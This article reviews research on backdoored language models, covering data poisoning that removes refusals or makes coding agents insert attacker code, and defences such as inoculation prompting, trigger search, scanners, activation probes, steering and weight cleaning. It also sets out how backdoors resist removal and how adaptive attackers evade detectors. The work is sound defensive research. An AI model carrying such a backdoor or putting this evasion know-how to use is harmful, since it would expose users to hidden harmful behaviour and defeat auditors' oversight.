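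The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger or aim, but must control the original instruction tuning. Kim and Lee did not test the defence against attackers who anticipated it, and they leave models targeted by several attackers to future work. The attacks they tested didn't involve answers to harmful questions, so it is uncertain how well the method works against backdoors that do.

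Two papers from June 2026 support the idea that training away one backdoor can remove others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* reports this effect in a Llama 3.1 model. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* applies the idea to finished models by planting a known backdoor and then training the model to behave normally when the backdoor's trigger appears. It also warns that, where the backdoor concerns harmful requests, the extra fine-tuning can itself weaken refusals.

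### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting works in the opposite way to the provider's safety trigger. The developer adds a prompt asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then removes it when people use the model. If the prompt accounts for the behaviour, training is less likely to make that behaviour the model's default. But the behaviour can still appear under unrelated prompts, and the model may fail to learn the useful parts of the same examples.

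*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, September 2026) proposed a version of inoculation prompting that treats clean examples differently. The developer first identifies a small set of examples that almost certainly lack the unwanted behaviour. These examples receive varied prompts that don't ask for it, and they appear repeatedly during training. All other examples receive the inoculation prompt. This shows the model that it should keep the useful behaviour in many contexts and confine the unwanted behaviour to the inoculation prompt.

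They tested this stratified method in six setups, using five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each setup had a different unwanted behaviour, such as flattery, writing in capitals or dangerous medical advice. In the main experiments, 5% of the data was clean, and repeating it raised its share of the training to 25%. In all six setups, the unwanted behaviour appeared less often under ordinary prompts than with standard inoculation. On average, the results were similar to those from a dataset with 25% or 50% clean examples and no repetition. The models also kept more of the useful behaviour on average, and tests of general ability showed no harm from the method.

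This approach works less well when the filter misses bad examples than when it flags clean ones. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues deliberately put bad examples in the supposedly clean set, the unwanted behaviour increased substantially, but putting clean examples in the suspect set made little difference. A developer could therefore set a low guardrail threshold, so that every doubtful example is treated as suspect but still used in training.

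The inoculation prompt can still bring out the unwanted behaviour, so the developer is in effect planting a known backdoor. Replacing up to half of the bad answers under that prompt with clean ones weakened the backdoor roughly in proportion, but didn't remove it. The developer could also train the model to respond to the prompt only when a password accompanies it, and then remove the password from users' requests.

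The developer must know which behaviour to ask for in the inoculation prompt, which is easier when the concern is compliance with harmful requests than when the attacker's aim is unknown. These experiments had no attacker, and most of the training examples openly showed the unwanted behaviour. A poisoned dataset may instead contain a hundred bad examples that share a secret trigger. The model could associate the harmful answers with that trigger, the inoculation prompt or both, and Dymkiewicz and colleagues did not test which.

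### Isolating or removing the backdoor

*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"), an article on the Russian security news site SecurityLab (Antipov, 2026), describes three methods for disabling backdoors before anyone activates them. One method lets the model learn the backdoor but confines it to a part that the developer can switch off. The researchers added several specialised blocks to the model and directed the malicious behaviour into one of them during training. They could then disable that block by setting a single control parameter to zero. According to Antipov, they tested the method on four families of models, three kinds of attack and two kinds of task. In most tests, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%, and ordinary answers changed little.

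Antipov doesn't explain how the training detects malicious behaviour when nobody knows which examples are poisoned, or say whether the tests included harmful questions or attackers who adapt to the defence. The method's usefulness depends on these details, so the reported figures are weaker evidence than the experiments described above.

The other two methods clean a model after training. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, first looked for where Llama 2 7B stores a backdoor by undoing the changes that poisoned training had made to different parts of the model. The backdoor still worked after they restored the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. Restoring the layers that process each token separately removed it, but only when they did this in at least 12 consecutive blocks. The backdoor was therefore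 spread across the model, with enough duplication to survive the loss of several parts.

Their method makes several copies of the suspect model and plants a different known backdoor in each. For every copy, it subtracts the weights of a matching copy trained only on the clean data:

$$\Delta_i = \theta_i^{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_i^{\text{clean}}$$

Changes due to ordinary fine-tuning largely cancel out. Components that change in the same way across the copies probably help connect triggers with behaviours in general. The defender suppresses those components in the suspect model, then fine-tunes it lightly to restore answer quality. The defender needs neither the trigger nor a clean version of the model, but must train many copies. Li and Kim report that this removes backdoors while preserving the model's abilities. Their tests covered slanted opinions, refusals and malicious code, but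 not answers to harmful questions.

The remaining method cleans LoRA adapters without retraining. It finds directions in the adapter's weights that carry the trigger's influence and removes them. For a single direction $v$ of length 1, the change to a weight matrix $W$ is

$$W' = W - (Wv)v^{\top}$$

so the cleaned matrix no longer responds to $v$. Antipov reports that this reduced success rates from almost 100% to less than 10%. But Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, found that such repairs can be shallow. Their own version of the method reduced a backdoor's success rate from 60.4% to 0% in under five seconds. They then retrained cleaned adapters on five examples intended to reactivate the backdoor. After one pass over those examples, the success rate was between 92% and 100% for most of the existing methods they tested, including a separate method by Li and Kim that removes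 directions from an adapter's weights. After two passes, it was 100% for all of them.

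## Testing a finished model for a backdoor

An auditor who receives a finished model usually doesn't have its training data or know the trigger, so ordinary safety tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Some auditors therefore search for the trigger. Others look for signs of a backdoor in the model's activations, or try to remove any backdoor without identifying the trigger.

### Guessing the trigger

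In 2024, twelve teams submitted valid entries to a competition to find the triggers in five backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B. Rando, Croce and colleagues (*Competition Report*, 2024) made the models by poisoning 25% of the preference data, a rate they chose to make every backdoor strong. It is five times the rate that Rando and Tramèr had called impractical.

For each model, the teams had to find one string $s$ that made the answers as harmful as possible, whatever the question. A clean reward model $r$, which gives harmful answers low scores, measured their success:

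$$\min_s \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(q_i, M(q_i + s))$$

The average scores, summed over the five models, were 12.0 with no string and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The top three of the twelve entries scored −33.4, −29.7 and −20.4. Five entries scored above zero, and one of those did slightly worse than submitting nothing would have. The runner-up recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final punctuation mark. On one model, the winners found a string that made the answers more harmful than the planted trigger did, although the two shared no tokens. An auditor who finds a string that removes refusals therefore can't assume that somebody planted it.

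The two leading entries relied on comparing the models. Each token in a model's vocabulary has a vector of weights, called an embedding. All five models came from the same original, so a token whose embedding differed greatly in one of them had probably appeared unusually often in that model's poisoned data. For four of the models, the winners used these differences to narrow about 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62. This reduced the number of possible five-token strings from about $3 \times 10^{22}$ to less than a billion.

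Rando and colleagues acknowledge that auditors rarely have several copies of a model, each with a different backdoor. The teams also knew that every model had a trigger, roughly how long it was, and that some triggers were readable English.

If the publisher started from a public model, an auditor may be able to compare the finished model with the original. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original and report that this helps auditors find hidden behaviours.

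Khilar's method calculates a statistic from the suspect model's weights and names the most suspicious token in the vocabulary, without running the model or needing a second one. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. This result is more convincing because Khilar fixed the rule before building the test models. Against an attacker who had adapted to the method, it identified a trigger token in 0 of 16 cases, and the adaptation did not lower the attack's success rate. Traces of the trigger remained in the weights, but the overall ranking no longer detected them.

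### Recovering the poisoned examples

A scanner from Microsoft also works from the model files alone, and its users don't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on a finding by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, that backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones.

The scanner samples 510 outputs in a way that often makes a model reproduce pieces of its fine-tuning data. It then looks for fragments that recur, since these may contain the trigger. Each short sequence $x$ from those fragments goes in front of some ordinary questions $p$ and receives a score:

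$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

Here $P$ is the set of questions, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the model uses the candidate when it processes the question. It is low for a planted trigger because the models processed triggers almost separately from the rest of the input. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the response is very predictable, and $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the candidate makes the model's usual response improbable. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and checks whether any of them substantially changes what the model writes.

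Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the false-alarm rate remains uncertain. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

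An older scanner, BAIT, did nearly as well as the new one on one group of models, versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Its detection rate was 77%, compared with 83% for the new scanner, a difference of less than one model in the twelve tested. Another scanner, ICLScan, reached 42%, although the team had given it the planted behaviour.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could elicit harmful responses. But models vary in how inexact the trigger can be, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use further training to make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger.

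The scanner was not tested on backdoors that make a chat model answer harmful questions, and it would probably need changes to find them. It tries candidate triggers on 27 simple questions, which such a model would answer normally with or without the trigger. An auditor would instead have to use harmful questions and a judge to assess the answers, which would differ from one question to the next. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the scanner works best when the planted output is fixed, and recommends it only as part of a wider defence. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so customers who can access a model only through a company's service can't use it.

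### Trigger search on 800 models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared search methods on several kinds of backdoor, including some that remove refusals. They fine-tuned about 800 backdoored models from six original models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours were answering harmful questions, labelling harmful messages as safe, writing in a negative tone and criticising a particular person. The triggers included a single word, a stated year, a politician's name, a style of slang and any mention of the person to be criticised. For every configuration, they also trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

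With the strongest refusal backdoor, adding the trigger raised the share of harmful questions answered from 1% to 64% on OLMo 3 7B and from 0% to 40% on Llama 3.3 70B. The attack hardly worked on Qwen3 4B, where the share rose only from 13% to 22%. Gemma 3 12B answered 45% of harmful questions without the trigger and 79% with it, so an ordinary safety test would have exposed the model.

Hughes and colleagues assumed that the auditor knows which behaviour to look for but has no clean model for comparison. Their simplest method tests about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger by adding each to about 150 test prompts, then ranks these candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17. The table gives the results they describe for refusals and safety labels.

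| Backdoor | Result for the planted trigger |
|---|---|
| Refusals, Llama 3.1 8B | First, at 97%, but the median for other candidates was 53% |
| Refusals, OLMo 3 7B | First, at 87% |
| Refusals, Qwen3 4B | 345th |
| Safety labels, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B | 83% to 100% |
| Safety labels, OLMo 3 7B | 23rd |
| Safety labels, Qwen3 4B | First, but 97% of random candidates also changed the label |

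Hughes and colleagues show that a trigger often stands out once someone tries it. They always put the planted trigger among the candidates, however, so their claim that the method recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective overstates what an auditor could do. An auditor can try every single token in a vocabulary, but not every longer phrase. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which appears to describe an earlier version of the benchmark, concludes that no technique reliably reveals backdoors.

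Three methods that build a prompt by following the model's gradients never recovered a trigger. They produced general-purpose jailbreaks instead. To tell jailbreaks from planted triggers, Hughes and colleagues looked at how an input interacts with the weights. Let $B(\theta, x)$ be the strength of the internal signal that accompanies a refusal when a model with weights $\theta$ receives input $x$. They calculated

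$$\sigma_1(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x} \right\rVert, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x)}$$

where $x_c$ is the input with candidate $c$ added. The first quantity measures how much a small change in the input can alter the signal's dependence on the weights. A planted trigger tends to bypass the refusal mechanism, which lowers $\rho$. Keeping only successful candidates with $\rho \le 0.8$ removed most of the false ones and almost none of the planted triggers. But the description of the method sets the limit at 0.7, and a limit adjusted after seeing the results would make the method look better than it would on new models.

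Inputs related to a meaning-based trigger also activate the backdoor, which should help an auditor find it. When the trigger was one president's name, the names of two other presidents activated the backdoor in up to 97% of tests. The backdoors also changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by up to 10 points, though an auditor would need the clean version of the model to notice the change.

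Knowing the planted behaviour hasn't been enough to find meaning-based triggers in realistic cases. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the behaviour to the trigger using the model's internal activations, but succeeded only with toy backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that can give an auditor clues about the trigger. On two public backdoored models, it found groups of prompts similar to the trigger in wording or theme, though none of these prompts activated the backdoor.

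### Reading the model's activations

A company that can't find a trigger might still catch it in use. In 2024, Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, which tested this on the models from the Sleeper Agents experiment. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. To build one, the researchers took a question such as whether the model was a helpful AI, paired it with the answers "yes" and "no", and recorded the activations $a$ for each version. The difference between the averages gives a direction $d$, and the probe scores any new prompt $x$ by how far its activations lie along that direction:

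$$d = \bar{a}_{\text{dangerous answer}} - \bar{a}_{\text{safe answer}}, \qquad s(x) = a(x) \cdot d$$

The probe built from one question and its two answers reached an AUROC of 99.3%, which means that a random prompt that activates the backdoor has a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a random prompt that doesn't. Nothing used to build the probe contained the trigger or the planted behaviour. The same method worked on several backdoored models, and it found no difference between the two groups of prompts in a model without a backdoor.

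Other results in the same post make this less impressive. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%, so the trigger must have changed the activations in a way that many probes could detect. Anthropic cautions that this change may result from how the researchers planted the backdoors. The 2025 paper *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* also suggests that these models may be too simple a test.

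Like a data filter, a probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms because triggers are rare. If the scores for prompts with triggers and safe prompts follow bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 99% means that a threshold catching 95% of triggers also flags 5% of safe prompts. With 100 triggers in a million prompts, that is about 50,000 false alarms.

Probes may work less well when the planted behaviour is answering harmful questions than they did on Anthropic's backdoors, which made the models write insecure code or insult the user. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, adding a trigger to a harmful question made its activations resemble those of harmless questions, so a probe for harmful requests could miss it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a trigger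 that makes a model switch from English to French. Language probes still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and into the later layers.

### From detecting to switching off

If a probe's direction shows when a backdoor is active, pushing the activations the opposite way might turn the backdoor off. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 24, 2026) tested this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. A direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post worked no better than random directions. No single adjustment disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger would have little need for the method.

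This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because a direction can reveal a behaviour without controlling it. Suppose the backdoor activates when $w \cdot a$ is large, for some direction $w$ in the activations. Steering replaces $a$ with $a - \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the push, and so

$$w \cdot (a - \alpha d) = w \cdot a - \alpha\,(w \cdot d)$$

If $d$ is at right angles to $w$, the push has no effect on the backdoor, however well $d$ separates the prompts. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that in models with a language-switching backdoor, some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while suppressing certain other features could stop it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise describes probes as useful for detection but unable to support claims about causes.

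A company could therefore use a probe to decide which requests to block or have a person check, but it shouldn't assume that steering along the probe's direction will make the model safe. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so a company that tries steering needs to check written answers too.

### Removing a backdoor without finding its trigger

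BEEAR, a method that Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, changes the weights instead. As Hughes and colleagues describe it, BEEAR makes use of the fact that triggers shift a model's internal representations in a fairly uniform way. A defender could then look for the shift without knowing which words cause it, and train the model to refuse even when the shift is present. In simplified form, training of this kind solves

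$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \; \ell\big(\theta;\; h(q) + \delta,\; \text{refusal}\big)$$

where $h(q)$ is the internal representation of a harmful question, $\delta$ is a shift no larger than $\epsilon$, and $\ell$ is the loss on a refusal. The inner step finds the shift that makes a refusal least likely, and the outer step adjusts the weights to make the model refuse anyway. This should suit a fixed phrase better than a topic or a writing style, which takes a different form in every prompt.

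*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a related method, targeted latent adversarial training, made it easier to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger, but that this doesn't guarantee success on other models. Fu and Gao's retraining tests are another reason for caution, because backdoors that seemed to have been removed returned.

Hughes and colleagues tried deleting parts of their models. Removing half of the attention heads cut the average success rate of the refusal backdoors from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the layers that process each token separately cut it to 7%. Both deletions left the models with only about three quarters of their score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The backdoors that made models write negatively were harder to remove. Deleting 90% of the model left its MMLU score no better than guessing, but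 the share of negative responses rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%.

*From Poisoned to Aware* applies reinforcement learning to a poisoned model until the model can write out its own trigger. Defenders then use the trigger to counter the backdoor.

### How a backdoored model could reach users

In *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 Microsoft report, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can cause a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Developers unknowingly plant the backdoor when they fine-tune on a poisoned dataset, and inherit it when they build on a poisoned checkpoint.

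In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the security firm AISLE demonstrated how such a backdoor might work. Its models repaired security flaws correctly but added a harmless extra line whenever the code came from one project. The trigger was the project's file paths and coding style, so an auditor would have no secret word to find. As with Yan and colleagues' topic triggers, ordinary use would activate the backdoor.

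Two incidents in autumn 2026 affected people who use or build AI tools, but both involved malicious software rather than backdoored models. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two releases of a Microsoft package for building AI agents contained code that stole login credentials. *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a fake coding extension that gave an attacker lasting remote access to the computer. In that title, "backdoor" has its older meaning of a hidden way into a computer. Malware scanners can look for code like this, including code hidden in a model's files, but a behaviour learned in training exists only in the model's weights, so there is no malicious code for a scanner to find.

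Finding a backdoored model online doesn't prove that someone carried out an attack. One of the backdoored models that Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned was a public reproduction of the Sleeper Agents experiment, which its makers had released for research. Still, many people use models that strangers have modified. Harabor and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face whose names indicate that someone has removed their refusals. Individuals uploaded most of them, and users have downloaded some of them millions of times.

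Public reports are a poor guide to how often attackers plant backdoors. Banerjee, writing about sabotage in general, points out that victims are reluctant to admit that someone has compromised their systems and attackers have no reason to advertise it. Victims may also not know that their model has a backdoor.
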